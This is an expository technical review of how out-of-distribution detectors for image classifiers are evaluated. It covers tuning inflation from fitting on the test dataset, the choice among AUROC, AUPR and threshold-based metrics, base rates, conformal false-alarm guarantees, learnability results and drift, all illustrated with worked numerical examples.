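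Because novel images may be unavailable in practice, Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which are in-distribution images altered slightly to mislead the classifier. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC fell only from 98.1% to 97.6%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 98.4% to 84.4%, and the share of house numbers that the detector accepted at the 95% threshold rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. Part of the loss may come from using adversarial images, which are an odd substitute for unfamiliar photographs.

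Novel images can also enter the training of the classifier itself. In Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues show the network a large auxiliary collection of outliers alongside the usual training images. For each outlier they add a penalty, multiplied by a constant λ:

penalty = −(1/K) Σ log p(k)

Here K is the number of classes and p(k) the softmax probability of class k. The penalty is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so training pushes the network towards low confidence on outliers. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC of the softmax score rose from 73.1% to 87.9%.

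Hendrycks and colleagues kept the auxiliary collection separate from the test sets and chose λ on other datasets. Their result is therefore better evidence about unseen sources than one from a detector tuned separately for each test set. For example, a network trained on house numbers became better at detecting emojis and street photographs of letters, although its auxiliary outliers were natural photographs. The separation was less complete for the CIFAR networks, whose outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection behind both CIFAR datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the images that appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but the remaining outliers still come from the same source as those datasets.

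### Why new images from the same dataset are not enough

Testing on images not used for tuning shows that the detector hasn't memorised individual pictures. It doesn't show whether the detector responds to novelty or to dataset identity, meaning the features, other than a new class, that mark an image as coming from a particular dataset.

Suppose a network computes two features for each image. For in-distribution images, both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One novel dataset consists of shrunken photographs. The shrinking leaves a trace that raises the mean of the first feature to 3, and the unfamiliar objects raise the mean of the second to 1. Another novel dataset has equally unfamiliar objects, but its images were not resized, so the mean of the first feature stays at 0 and the mean of the second is again 1. The standard deviation is 1 in every case.

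The best linear score for the shrunken photographs gives the two features weights of 3 and 1. Its AUROC is 0.987 on those photographs and the same on new images from that dataset, because they carry the same trace. On the unresized photographs, its AUROC is only 0.588. The second feature alone would reach 0.760 on both datasets. The first score would look much better in a test on held-out shrunken photographs, although it is worse on images without the trace.

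Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a classifier using images distorted with noise as the outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new kinds of novel images no better than before.

Liang and colleagues argue that the choice of tuning dataset hardly matters for ODIN. They tuned it on each of seven novel datasets and tested it on the others. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 for resized TinyImageNet photographs was 7.5% when ODIN was tuned on any of six datasets and 14.9% when it was tuned on cropped LSUN scenes. Both figures are far below the plain softmax score's 40.7%. This is good evidence that ODIN's two settings can carry over from one novel dataset to another, but both networks in the comparison were trained on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers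 as the novel images. Tuning ODIN on adversarial images instead of house numbers lowered its AUROC from 93.9% to 72.0%, below the softmax score's 79.5%.

### A third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tune a detector on one outlier dataset and test it on another. For example, an experimenter might train a classifier on MNIST, use notMNIST letters to choose the threshold and any other settings, and then measure how well the detector separates MNIST digits from FashionMNIST clothing. The experimenter repeats this for every compatible combination of three datasets and averages the results. Shafaei and colleagues recommend datasets with no classes in common.

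The study included more than 10,000 experiments with seven image datasets and two kinds of noise. It measured accuracy on equal numbers of in-distribution and novel images, so a random detector scores 50%. One method was an ordinary two-class classifier trained to separate in-distribution images from one novel dataset. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy dropped to 68% when the novel images came from a third. Methods with more freedom to adapt to the novel images tended to lose the most accuracy.

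ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy on them was below 80%. Comparing each input with the nearest training image beat the softmax threshold on average. These results are from 2018 and 2019, and stronger networks have since raised the scores on many tests.

Accuracy can fall on a new dataset either because the scores no longer separate novel images from familiar ones or because the threshold no longer lies between them. Suppose all digits score below 0.1 and the tuning images, which are pure noise, score above 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. If clothing scores about 0.3, the detector misses all of it and its accuracy falls to 50%, although every item of clothing outscores every digit and the AUROC is 1. A threshold set on digits alone would avoid this. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine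 Similarity* (2019) adds the AUROC to the same kind of evaluation, choosing each method's settings on one novel dataset and averaging the results over the others.

### Leaving out the whole novel dataset

A preprint from October 2026 measures how much of a fitted detector's AUROC depends on having used the test dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, split the in-distribution images into halves A and B, and each novel dataset t into halves t_a and t_b. They then fit the same kind of score in two ways:

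w(t) = AUROC on B and t_b, after fitting on A and t_a

h(t) = AUROC on B and t_b, after fitting on A and the u_a of every other novel dataset u

The within protocol, w, corresponds to the usual check on new images from the same dataset. The hold-out protocol, h, keeps the whole of dataset t out of the fit. Both use the same test images. The inflation is the average difference over the set T of novel datasets:

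I = (1/|T|) Σ (w(t) − h(t))

In the example with shrunken photographs, w is 0.987 and h is 0.760 for the shrunken dataset, while w is 0.760 and h is 0.588 for the unresized one. The inflation averages about 0.20 over the two datasets.

Lee and Kang used 11 publicly available ImageNet networks with five novel datasets, and six network architectures that they trained on CIFAR-100, three times each, with six novel datasets. They also needed a good score that uses no novel images, so that they could tell whether fitting helps at all. Their score, VarRatio, starts from the Mahalanobis distance d(c) between an image and the centre of each class c:

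VarRatio = log min d(c) − log Var d(c)

A familiar image tends to lie close to one class and far from the others. With three classes, its distances might be 1, 9 and 11, which have a variance of 18.7 and give a score of −2.9. A novel image's distances might be 6, 8 and 10, which have a variance of 2.7 and give a score of 0.8.

The table gives average AUROCs in percent. "Kept" is the AUROC under the hold-out protocol. The 13 summaries are numbers such as the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the two largest logits.

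| What the builder fits | Parameters (ImageNet) | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, kept | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0 | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, on the test dataset | 1 | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear score on 13 summaries | 13 | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network on 13 summaries | 140,000 | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
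| Linear score on all features | about 1,000 | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| Neural network on all features | 660,000 | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |
| One constant, on a validation dataset | 1 | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |

On ImageNet, the linear score on all features appears to improve on VarRatio by 9.8 points. When the fit excludes the test dataset, the gain shrinks to 2.5 points, but it is still real and occurs on all 11 networks. On CIFAR-100, the same exclusion turns an apparent gain of 13.7 points into a loss of 6.1, so using novel images to fit the score produced a worse detector than VarRatio, which doesn't use them.

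The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the linear score's FPR95 rises from 5.0% under the within protocol to 35.3% under the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 26.2% to 79.8%. VarRatio accepts 72.7% of the novel images on CIFAR-100.

Bitterwolf and colleagues' inspection of the novel datasets provides separate evidence that the fitted detector recognises datasets. Its AUROC averaged 98.91 over five datasets, so it was at least 94.5 on SSB-hard, even if the other four reached 100. But 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they checked show a trained class. By the same calculation as for Places, this would limit a perfect detector of new classes to an AUROC of about 79. To score much higher, a detector has to use something other than the absence of trained classes.

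This contamination also makes the kept figure understate the detector's ability to detect new classes. The linear score's inflation on SSB-hard was 15.1 points, the highest of the five. Contamination doesn't explain the whole effect, because the loss was still 7.6 points on NINCO, which was checked by hand.

### The constant that carried over

Lee and Kang found one kind of tuning with no inflation on average. It chooses a single constant a in the score

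min d(c) − a · Var d(c)

The OpenOOD benchmark designates OpenImage-O as the novel validation dataset for ImageNet and TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100. Lee and Kang picked the constant from 26 values on the validation dataset and used it for every test set. Choosing it on the other test sets instead gave almost the same AUROC, with differences of −0.02 points on ImageNet and +0.01 on CIFAR-100.

The separation is incomplete because each validation dataset is also one of the test sets, though only one of five on ImageNet and one of six on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 average also hides differences between architectures, which ranged from −1.19 to +0.52 points.

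A single constant can only change the balance between two quantities, so it can encode little of what is peculiar to a dataset. Still, when Lee and Kang chose the constant separately on each test dataset, this inflated the AUROC by 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100.

### Why access to class identity matters

The number of fitted parameters explains little of the inflation. Lee and Kang kept the 13 summaries as input and replaced the linear score with larger and larger neural networks, with up to 540,000 parameters. On ImageNet, the inflation rose from 1.9 to 3.6 points. A linear score on all the features has about a thousand parameters, yet its inflation was 7.3 points.

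The features contain more information about which trained classes an image resembles. Suppose a novel dataset has many striped fabrics, and the network places them unusually close to the zebra class. A detector fitted to the distances from each trained class can then use closeness to zebras as a sign of novelty. This helps it detect other images from the same dataset but not unfamiliar plants.

To test this explanation, Lee and Kang fitted one linear score to the list of class distances in its original order and another to the same distances sorted from smallest to largest. For example, the lists (2, 9, 7) and (7, 2, 9) both become (2, 7, 9). Sorting keeps all the distances but removes which class each belongs to. It reduced the inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100, and it did so on all 17 networks. The two scores have the same number of parameters,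 so capacity can't account for the difference.

A formula connects the two influences. Let Δ_t be the displacement from the centre of the in-distribution features to the centre of novel dataset t, measured relative to the spread of the features. The best linear score for t points along Δ_t. A score fitted on the other datasets points along their average displacement, which lies at an angle θ_t to Δ_t. The separation that it loses is

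‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

The shrunken photographs have a displacement of (3, 1), whose length is √10, or 3.16. The unresized dataset has a displacement of (0, 1), so the cosine of the angle between the two displacements is 1/3.16, or 0.316. The loss is 3.16 × (1 − 0.316) = 2.16, which reduces the separation from 3.16 to 1 and the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.760.

Fitting with more features lengthens the displacement, and hiding class identity makes the displacements of different datasets more parallel. On ImageNet, the average cosine between displacements was 0.91 for inputs without class identity and 0.42 for inputs with it. The formula assumes a linear score and the same spread in both groups. Over 274 combinations of input and network, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses, which ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the predicted values.

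### How far the result extends

Other researchers have had little time to repeat or challenge Lee and Kang's measurements. Shafaei and colleagues had already found large losses on a third dataset, using older networks and a different measure, which makes the direction of the result credible. The size of the inflation is less certain because it was measured on two benchmarks with two kinds of fit, and Lee and Kang used half of each novel dataset for fitting, usually thousands of images. We therefore can't correct the published results of ODIN or of Lee and colleagues by subtracting seven or twenty points.

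The loss also depends on how many other datasets the fit includes. For the unsorted class distances on ImageNet, the inflation was 13.7 points when the fit used one other novel dataset and 8.3 when it used four, and it was still falling. Fitting on a much broader collection, such as the one in Outlier Exposure, might reduce the loss further. Lee and Kang didn't test that, because they left the classifiers' training unchanged.

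### What a paper has to disclose

A reader can interpret an AUROC only if the paper lists every use of novel images before the test. The detector's developers may have used them to train the network, choose a setting, fit weights or decide the sign of the score. They may also have tried several detectors and reported the one that did best on the novel images. For each use, the paper should name the dataset, give the number of images, and state whether it shares classes or a source with the test sets. Stating that the detector was validated on held-out images isn't enough, because those images may come from the test dataset.

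The paper should also state whether one unchanged detector produced all the results. Seven AUROCs from ODIN with seven different settings are results for seven different detectors. Researchers who study classifiers that must work on data from new sources call a choice based on the test data "oracle selection", and Lee and Kang cite a proposal that authors should label such results. In their own comparison, they starred four rival detectors whose constants they had chosen on the test sets.

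If the builders fitted anything on novel images, they should report the AUROC for each dataset with that whole dataset left out of the fit, along with the AUROC of a score that needs no novel images. On CIFAR-100, the linear score averages 74.70 when the test dataset is left out, and the unfitted score averages 80.84. Reporting both beside the 94.51 would show that the unfitted score is the better choice for images from a new source.

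## Thresholds and base rates, which the area leaves out

Two detectors can have the same AUROC on the same held-out dataset and behave very differently in use. Suppose detector A ranks 80% of novel inputs above every in-distribution input and the other 20% below every in-distribution input. Detector B ranks 20% of in-distribution inputs above every novel input and the other 80% below every novel input. Both detectors correctly order 80% of the pairs of one novel and one in-distribution input, so both have an AUROC of 0.80.

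If an operator accepts false alarms on 1% of in-distribution inputs, detector A detects 80% of novel inputs and detector B detects none, because B's highest scores all belong to in-distribution inputs. If the operator accepts false alarms on 20%, B detects every novel input and A still detects only 80%.

The same effect occurs with less extreme score distributions. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) simulated three detectors, each with an AUROC of 84.68%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detectors missed 46%, 54% and 80% of the novel inputs.

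### The useful part of the curve

AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant to a post office that would turn off the detector if it flagged half the mail.

The partial AUC is the area under part of the curve, usually from a false-alarm rate of 0 up to some limit. Dividing it by the limit gives the average detection rate in that range. With a limit of 10%, detector A has a partial area of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or an average detection rate of 80%, and detector B has 0 for both. A random detector averages half of whatever limit is chosen, which is 5% here.

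Someone has to choose the limit, and when two curves cross, as these do, that choice can determine which detector scores higher. An experimenter who most wants to avoid misses can restrict the area to high detection rates instead. Above a detection rate of 90%, the area under detector A's curve is 0, while detector B's is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

A simpler remedy is to report the detection rate at one stated false-alarm rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, much as FPR95 does at 5%. Very low rates require many in-distribution images. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector flags only ten of 10,000 test digits, so a few oddly written ones can move the threshold a long way.

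The full area is still often a good guide. Mittag and colleagues picked the best detector for each of nine simulated faults, once by AUROC and once by the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. The two choices were the same for eight faults. For the ninth, a detector with a lower AUROC gave fewer false alarms.

### One novel input in a thousand

Suppose a detector flags 95% of novel inputs and 5% of in-distribution inputs. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 99%. In a test with equal numbers of novel and in-distribution inputs, 95% of the inputs it flags are novel.

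Suppose the detector processes a million inputs, of which one in 1,000 is novel. It flags 950 of the 1,000 novel inputs and misses the other 50. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 inputs that aren't novel, which is 49,950. Only 950 of the 50,900 flagged inputs, or 1.9%, are novel. If a person needs ten seconds to check each flagged image, checking them all takes about 141 hours.

The detector and its ROC curve are the same in every row of this table:

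| Base rate | Share of flagged inputs that are novel |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more novel inputs through. With the same bell curves, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives a detection rate of about 58%. The detector then flags 999 in-distribution inputs and 579 novel ones, so 37% of the flagged inputs are novel and checking them takes less than five hours. But 421 novel inputs pass, up from 50.

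Which threshold is better depends on what the mistakes cost. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs C, the average cost per input is

π(1 − D)M + (1 − π)FC

where π is the base rate. On the million inputs, detector A can work with no false alarms and 200 misses, and detector B with no misses and 199,800 false alarms. The totals are equal when a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm. Below that ratio detector A is cheaper, and above it detector B is.

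A common rule is to pick the threshold with the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. This minimises the expected loss only if a miss is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that is again 999 here. In a test with equal groups, this ratio is 1, so the rule weights the two mistakes equally.

### AUROC or AUPR for rare events

Many researchers conclude that the AUPR is the better measure when positives are rare, because it uses precision, which depends on the base rate. Detectors A and B show why this seems reasonable. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, but their AUPRs differ greatly at a base rate of one in 1,000. Detector A reaches a recall of 80% with perfect precision and has an AUPR of 0.80. Detector B flags 199,800 in-distribution inputs before its first novel one, so its precision never exceeds 0.5%, and its AUPR is about 0.0025, compared with a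 chance level of 0.001.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim. They write the two areas in nearly the same form:

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t)/P(t)

Both averages are taken over the scores t of the novel inputs, and P(t) is the share of all inputs that score above t. The factor 1 − π is the same for every detector in a test, so the areas rank detectors differently only because the AUPR divides each false-alarm rate by P(t). This division gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where P(t) is small.

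The ten images from the earlier example show the effect. Ranked from highest score to lowest, with C for a character and D for a digit, they are C C D C C D D C D D. The characters in fourth and eighth place are each directly below a digit. Moving either one up a place corrects one of the 25 pairs and raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.84. But the AUPR rises from 0.835 to 0.885 if the fourth-place character moves up, and only to 0.853 if the eighth-place one does.

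McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the AUPR and the AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter, whatever the base rate. If false alarms matter more, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising drug candidates, the AUPR is suitable because it gives the most weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking. If misses matter more, as in cancer screening, the operator will choose a low threshold, and the positives most likely to be missed will be those near the bottom of the ranking. The AUPR gives these little weight, so McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUROC. They also recommend it for comparing models when nobody knows yet how they will be used.

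McDermott and colleagues also object to AUPR on grounds of fairness. Suppose one post office receives novel images more often than a second. They prove that, if the scores are well calibrated for the second office and novel images are rare enough there, the correction that raises the AUPR most will almost certainly involve two images from the first. In simulations with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, choosing changes by AUPR favoured the group with 5%, and in one version it made the ranking within the other group worse. Choosing by AUROC improved the rankings within both groups. On four real datasets, the evidence was mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives and clearer where the rates differed more.

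A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that call the AUPR better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. This shows that the claim spread without much checking, though not that it is false.

Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, cite a study in which precision-recall measures better reflected how well detectors locate defects when defective pixels are rare. But they also cite one in which changing the share of anomalies in the test inflated the AUPR.

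The theorem of McDermott and colleagues refutes the idea that rarity alone settles the choice of metric. At a base rate of one in 1,000, detector B is the better one if a miss is worse than 999 false alarms, yet choosing by AUPR would rule it out. But the AUROC, which treats all mistakes equally, doesn't suit an operator who can check only a few hundred images a day either. That operator needs the detection rate and the precision at the chosen threshold, calculated for the base rate expected in use.

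### Measures that reward a wider gap

The AUROC also leaves out how hard it is to find a good threshold. Suppose one detector gives every digit a score of 0.49 and every character 0.51, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both have an AUROC of 1. A threshold of 0.6 separates digits from characters perfectly for the second detector, but for the first it misses every character.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC, to capture this difference. It requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, measure the area under each curve, and average the two areas:

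AUTC = ½ [∫ F(t) dt + ∫ (1 − D(t)) dt]

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and lower values are better. The first integral equals the average score of the in-distribution inputs, and the second equals one minus the average score of the novel inputs. The AUTC therefore depends only on the difference between the two averages. It is 0 if all digits score 0 and all characters score 1, and 0.5 if the averages are equal. The detector with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 has an AUTC of 0.49, and the one with 0.1 and 0.9 has 0.10.

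For the ten images, the digits' scores average 0.116 and the characters' 0.326, which gives an AUTC of (0.116 + 0.674)/2 = 0.395. Squaring all the scores raises the AUTC to 0.443, and taking their square roots lowers it to 0.376. Neither change affects the ranking or the ROC curve, so two laboratories could report different AUTCs for effectively the same detector. A score without an upper limit, such as the Mahalanobis score, must also be mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and the choice of mapping affects the AUTC.

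Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. They also point out that the AUTC gives misses and false alarms equal weight and rewards scores near 0 and 1, even when an operator would prefer scores that can be read as probabilities. A wide gap helps if scores drift by a fixed amount after deployment, but a rescaling that widens the gap can also enlarge the drift. The gap should therefore be compared with the drift, which the AUTC doesn't measure.

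Their own experiment shows how the AUTC can mislead. They compared two detectors based on networks trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP, which is designed to preserve distances between images. With TinyImageNet photographs as the novel inputs, SNGP had the better (lower) AUTC, 26.4% against 33.6%. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, SNGP missed 14.1% of these photographs, while ODIN missed 4.3%.

Their advice to use one threshold for all novel datasets is easier to defend. Papers often compute error rates with a separate threshold for each novel dataset, which an operator can't do. The table shows the share of novel images that ODIN missed at two thresholds, each applied to every novel dataset. The first accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The second makes the miss rate equal to the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-100, the validation set, and has a false-alarm rate of 19.6%.

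| Novel inputs | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 19.6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LSUN scenes | 97.9% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| SVHN house numbers | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |

The detector has an AUROC of 89.9%, which is on the border of excellent on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale, but it accepts half the house-number images as in-distribution at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

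### Restricting the thresholds

Zhang and Du work on industrial inspection, where a detector gives every pixel of a product photograph a score and marks those that look defective. They start from the area between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, plotted against the threshold:

AUKS = ∫ (D(t) − F(t)) dt

The KS in AUKS stands for Kolmogorov and Smirnov, whose test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Over the full range from 0 to 1, the AUKS equals 1 − 2 × AUTC, so the two contain the same information. Zhang and Du found that the full-range AUKS ranked detectors poorly because it includes many thresholds that nobody would use.

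Their Bounded AUKS averages D(t) − F(t) over a limited range of thresholds, which they set from the scores of defect-free samples alone:

- The lower limit is the median score plus twice the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the median.
- The upper limit is the score that an estimated 1% of normal samples exceed. Zhang and Du find it by fitting a standard curve for extreme values to the highest tenth of the scores, because the raw data are sparse there.

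Under their assumptions about the shape of the scores, the lower limit gives a false-alarm rate of 11% to 16%, so the range covers rates from about 1% up to that level. Detector A would do well in this range, and detector B would get a negative value.

On MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products, ten detectors had average AUROCs from 0.947 to 0.985 and Bounded AUKS values from 0.635 to 0.833. One detector ranked eighth by AUROC and third by Bounded AUKS. On photographs of cashews from another collection, three detectors had AUROCs within 0.0022 of each other. The one that produced the cleanest outlines ranked last by AUROC but first by Bounded AUKS.

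A wider spread of values doesn't by itself make a measure better, and the agreement with visual inspection comes from a few selected cases. Zhang and Du didn't test whether a higher Bounded AUKS predicts fewer mistakes at a threshold used later. Calculating Bounded AUKS also requires labelled defects for the detection rate, though not for the limits.

The Bounded AUKS keeps part of the AUTC's weakness. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the measure, but squaring them generally does, because the measure averages over equal steps of the score. Computing a false-alarm rate requires only in-distribution inputs, although Zhang and Du reject measures with fixed limits on that rate because, they argue, computing it requires labels for the anomalies. They already need known normal samples to set their own limits. A partial AUC between false-alarm rates of 1% and 13% would need the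 same data and would not change under any rescaling that preserves the ranking.

The range may also be wrong when novel images are rare. If one image in 1,000 is novel, a million images include 1,000 novel ones, and even the strictest threshold in the range would flag about 10,000 familiar ones.

### A guarantee on false alarms

An operator can set a threshold without novel inputs and with almost no assumptions about the scores. Suppose the operator sets aside 999 in-distribution inputs that were not used to build the detector, and flags a new input only if its score is above the tenth highest of theirs. If the new input is also in-distribution and the 1,000 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. A false alarm occurs only if the score ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000,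 or 1%. Tied scores can only lower the probability of a false alarm.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this method, which belongs to a family called conformal inference. For a new input and n calibration inputs, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Flagging inputs with p ≤ 0.01 gives the same rule. It works with any novelty score, including a bad one.

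The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. A particular set fixes one threshold, and the false-alarm rate at that threshold may be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that gives the distribution of this rate when the scores have no ties. With 999 calibration inputs and the threshold at the tenth largest score, the rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and 1.5% for about 7%. For the million inputs, the central 95% of this distribution corresponds to about 4,800 to 17,000 false alarms.

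More calibration data narrow the range. The relative spread is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of calibration inputs above the threshold. Ten such inputs give a spread of about 32%, and 100 give 10%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the operator needs about 100,000 calibration inputs to get the 10% spread. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) raises the same problem for published AUROCs and error rates, which also come from finite samples, and proposes conformal versions of both.

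A cautious operator can instead raise the threshold. With the sixth largest of the 999 scores in place of the tenth, the false-alarm rate stays at or below 1% for about 93% of calibration sets. A bound that holds for every threshold at once costs much more. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives one that adds

√(log(2/δ) / 2m)

to the intended rate, where m is the number of calibration inputs and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 999 inputs and δ = 10%, this adds 3.9 percentage points to an intended 1%. Bates and colleagues derive bounds that are much tighter for the highest scores, where outlier detectors usually set their thresholds.

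Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, false alarms can far outnumber the novel inputs that are flagged, as the base-rate example shows. Bates and colleagues therefore also control the expected share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. They use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from smallest to largest. To keep the expected share at or below 10%, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. The p-values aren't independent, because they all use the same calibration set, but Bates and colleagues prove that the 10% limit still holds on average over calibration sets.

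This requires a large calibration set when novel inputs are rare. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 0.001. In a batch of a million, the procedure then needs at least 10,000 inputs at that value before it flags any. Even if all 1,000 novel inputs outscored the whole calibration set, only about 1,000 familiar ones would share their p-value, so the procedure would flag nothing. With a detector this good, about 9,000 calibration inputs would be enough for the procedure to flag the 1,000 novel inputs, along with about 111 familiar ones.

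### No matching guarantee on misses

Calibrating a detector on familiar inputs does not limit how many novel inputs it misses. A random detector calibrated to a 1% false-alarm rate, for example, detects only 1% of novel inputs. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* states that controlling false positives does not bound the false-negative rate.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) makes the same distinction for a detector built on a generative model. In-distribution data are enough to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, but balancing false alarms against misses requires novel data. If the generative model fits the training data poorly, calibration still keeps the false-alarm rate at its target, but the detector misses more novel inputs, and an operator who monitored only false alarms wouldn't notice.

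Part of the problem is that familiar and novel inputs may overlap, as handwritten 1s do with the vertical strokes of some alphabets. But the difficulty remains even when they never overlap. Two papers examine when examples of familiar inputs are enough to learn a good detector: *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025).

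In this theory, the learner is given a family of possible situations, each with one distribution of familiar inputs and one of novel inputs. It receives examples of familiar inputs from one situation, without being told which. Detection is learnable if some procedure, given enough examples, almost always gets close to the lowest possible error rate in every situation in the family.

Fang and colleagues showed that learning to detect novel inputs can be impossible even under strict conditions. For one set-up in which familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, they proved that detection is learnable only if the learner can choose from every possible rule except the one that flags everything. Garov and Chaudhuri then proved that, for inputs described by any fixed number of continuous values, even this freedom isn't enough if the only assumption is that the two groups don't overlap. Detection remains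 unlearnable even if the required number of examples can vary from one situation to another.

Suppose every input is a number. In the first situation, familiar inputs fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and novel inputs fall between 2 and 3. In the second, familiar inputs take one of a trillion evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and novel inputs fall in the gaps between those values. A thousand familiar examples look practically the same in both situations. A detector that accepts unseen values between 0 and 1 misses every novel input in the second situation, while one that flags them raises a false alarm on almost every familiar input in the first. Collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem, because the gaps could always be narrower.

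Garov and Chaudhuri found several additional assumptions that make detection learnable:

- A known minimum distance separates familiar inputs from novel ones. A detector can then accept only inputs within that distance of a training example, so it never accepts a novel one.
- The groups don't overlap, and the density of one of them can't change abruptly from place to place. This rules out the trillion narrow spikes.
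- The familiar inputs fill a region without holes or dents and have a probability density, and no novel input lies in that region.

Under the first two assumptions, limiting the size of the familiar region also ensures that some fixed number of examples is enough for every situation in the family, but under the third, no fixed number is enough even with that limit.

These results explain how detectors can work despite the negative theorems, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that common test datasets may have such favourable properties. But an operator can't check the minimum distance using familiar inputs alone. It could also take an extremely large number of training examples to cover the space of 28-by-28-pixel images closely enough.

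The impossibility results concern guarantees that hold for every novel distribution in a large family. If an operator has a sample of the novel inputs that will arrive in use, the conformal argument also bounds the miss rate. With 99 such inputs, flagging every score at or above the fifth lowest gives a miss rate of at most 5% on average. The false-alarm rate at that threshold may be very high. The 5% bound also applies only to novel inputs exchangeable with the sample, so a threshold set on Omniglot characters gives no guarantee for printed letters.

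### Drift and correlated inputs

The guarantee on false alarms depends on the calibration inputs and later familiar inputs being exchangeable. A new scanner, different pens or a change of season can break this condition by making later familiar inputs score higher than the calibration inputs did. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal p-values to generative design, states the same condition and mentions extensions for inputs whose distribution has changed.

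*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measures the effect of such drift between training and test data. A detector calibrated on in-distribution training data had 1.94 times the intended false-alarm rate across the settings tested. At an intended rate of 1%, that would be about 19,400 false alarms in the million-input example instead of about 10,000. Correcting for a shift in the features' average didn't help, because their spread had changed.

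In *Beyond AUROC*, a study of language models, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that detectors with a high AUROC could have low detection rates at the deployed threshold. They also found that thresholds set on curated harmless requests often produced more false alarms than allowed on real users' requests.

Recalibrating on recent inputs can correct for drift, but any novel inputs among them raise the threshold. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes estimating an upper limit π̂ on the share of novel inputs in the stream, then setting the threshold so that at most a share α(1 − π̂) of the stream exceeds it. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α even if every flagged input is familiar. But if 5% of the stream is novel and α is 1%, the detector can flag at most 0.95% of the stream, so it misses at least 81% of the novel inputs, however good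 its scores are.

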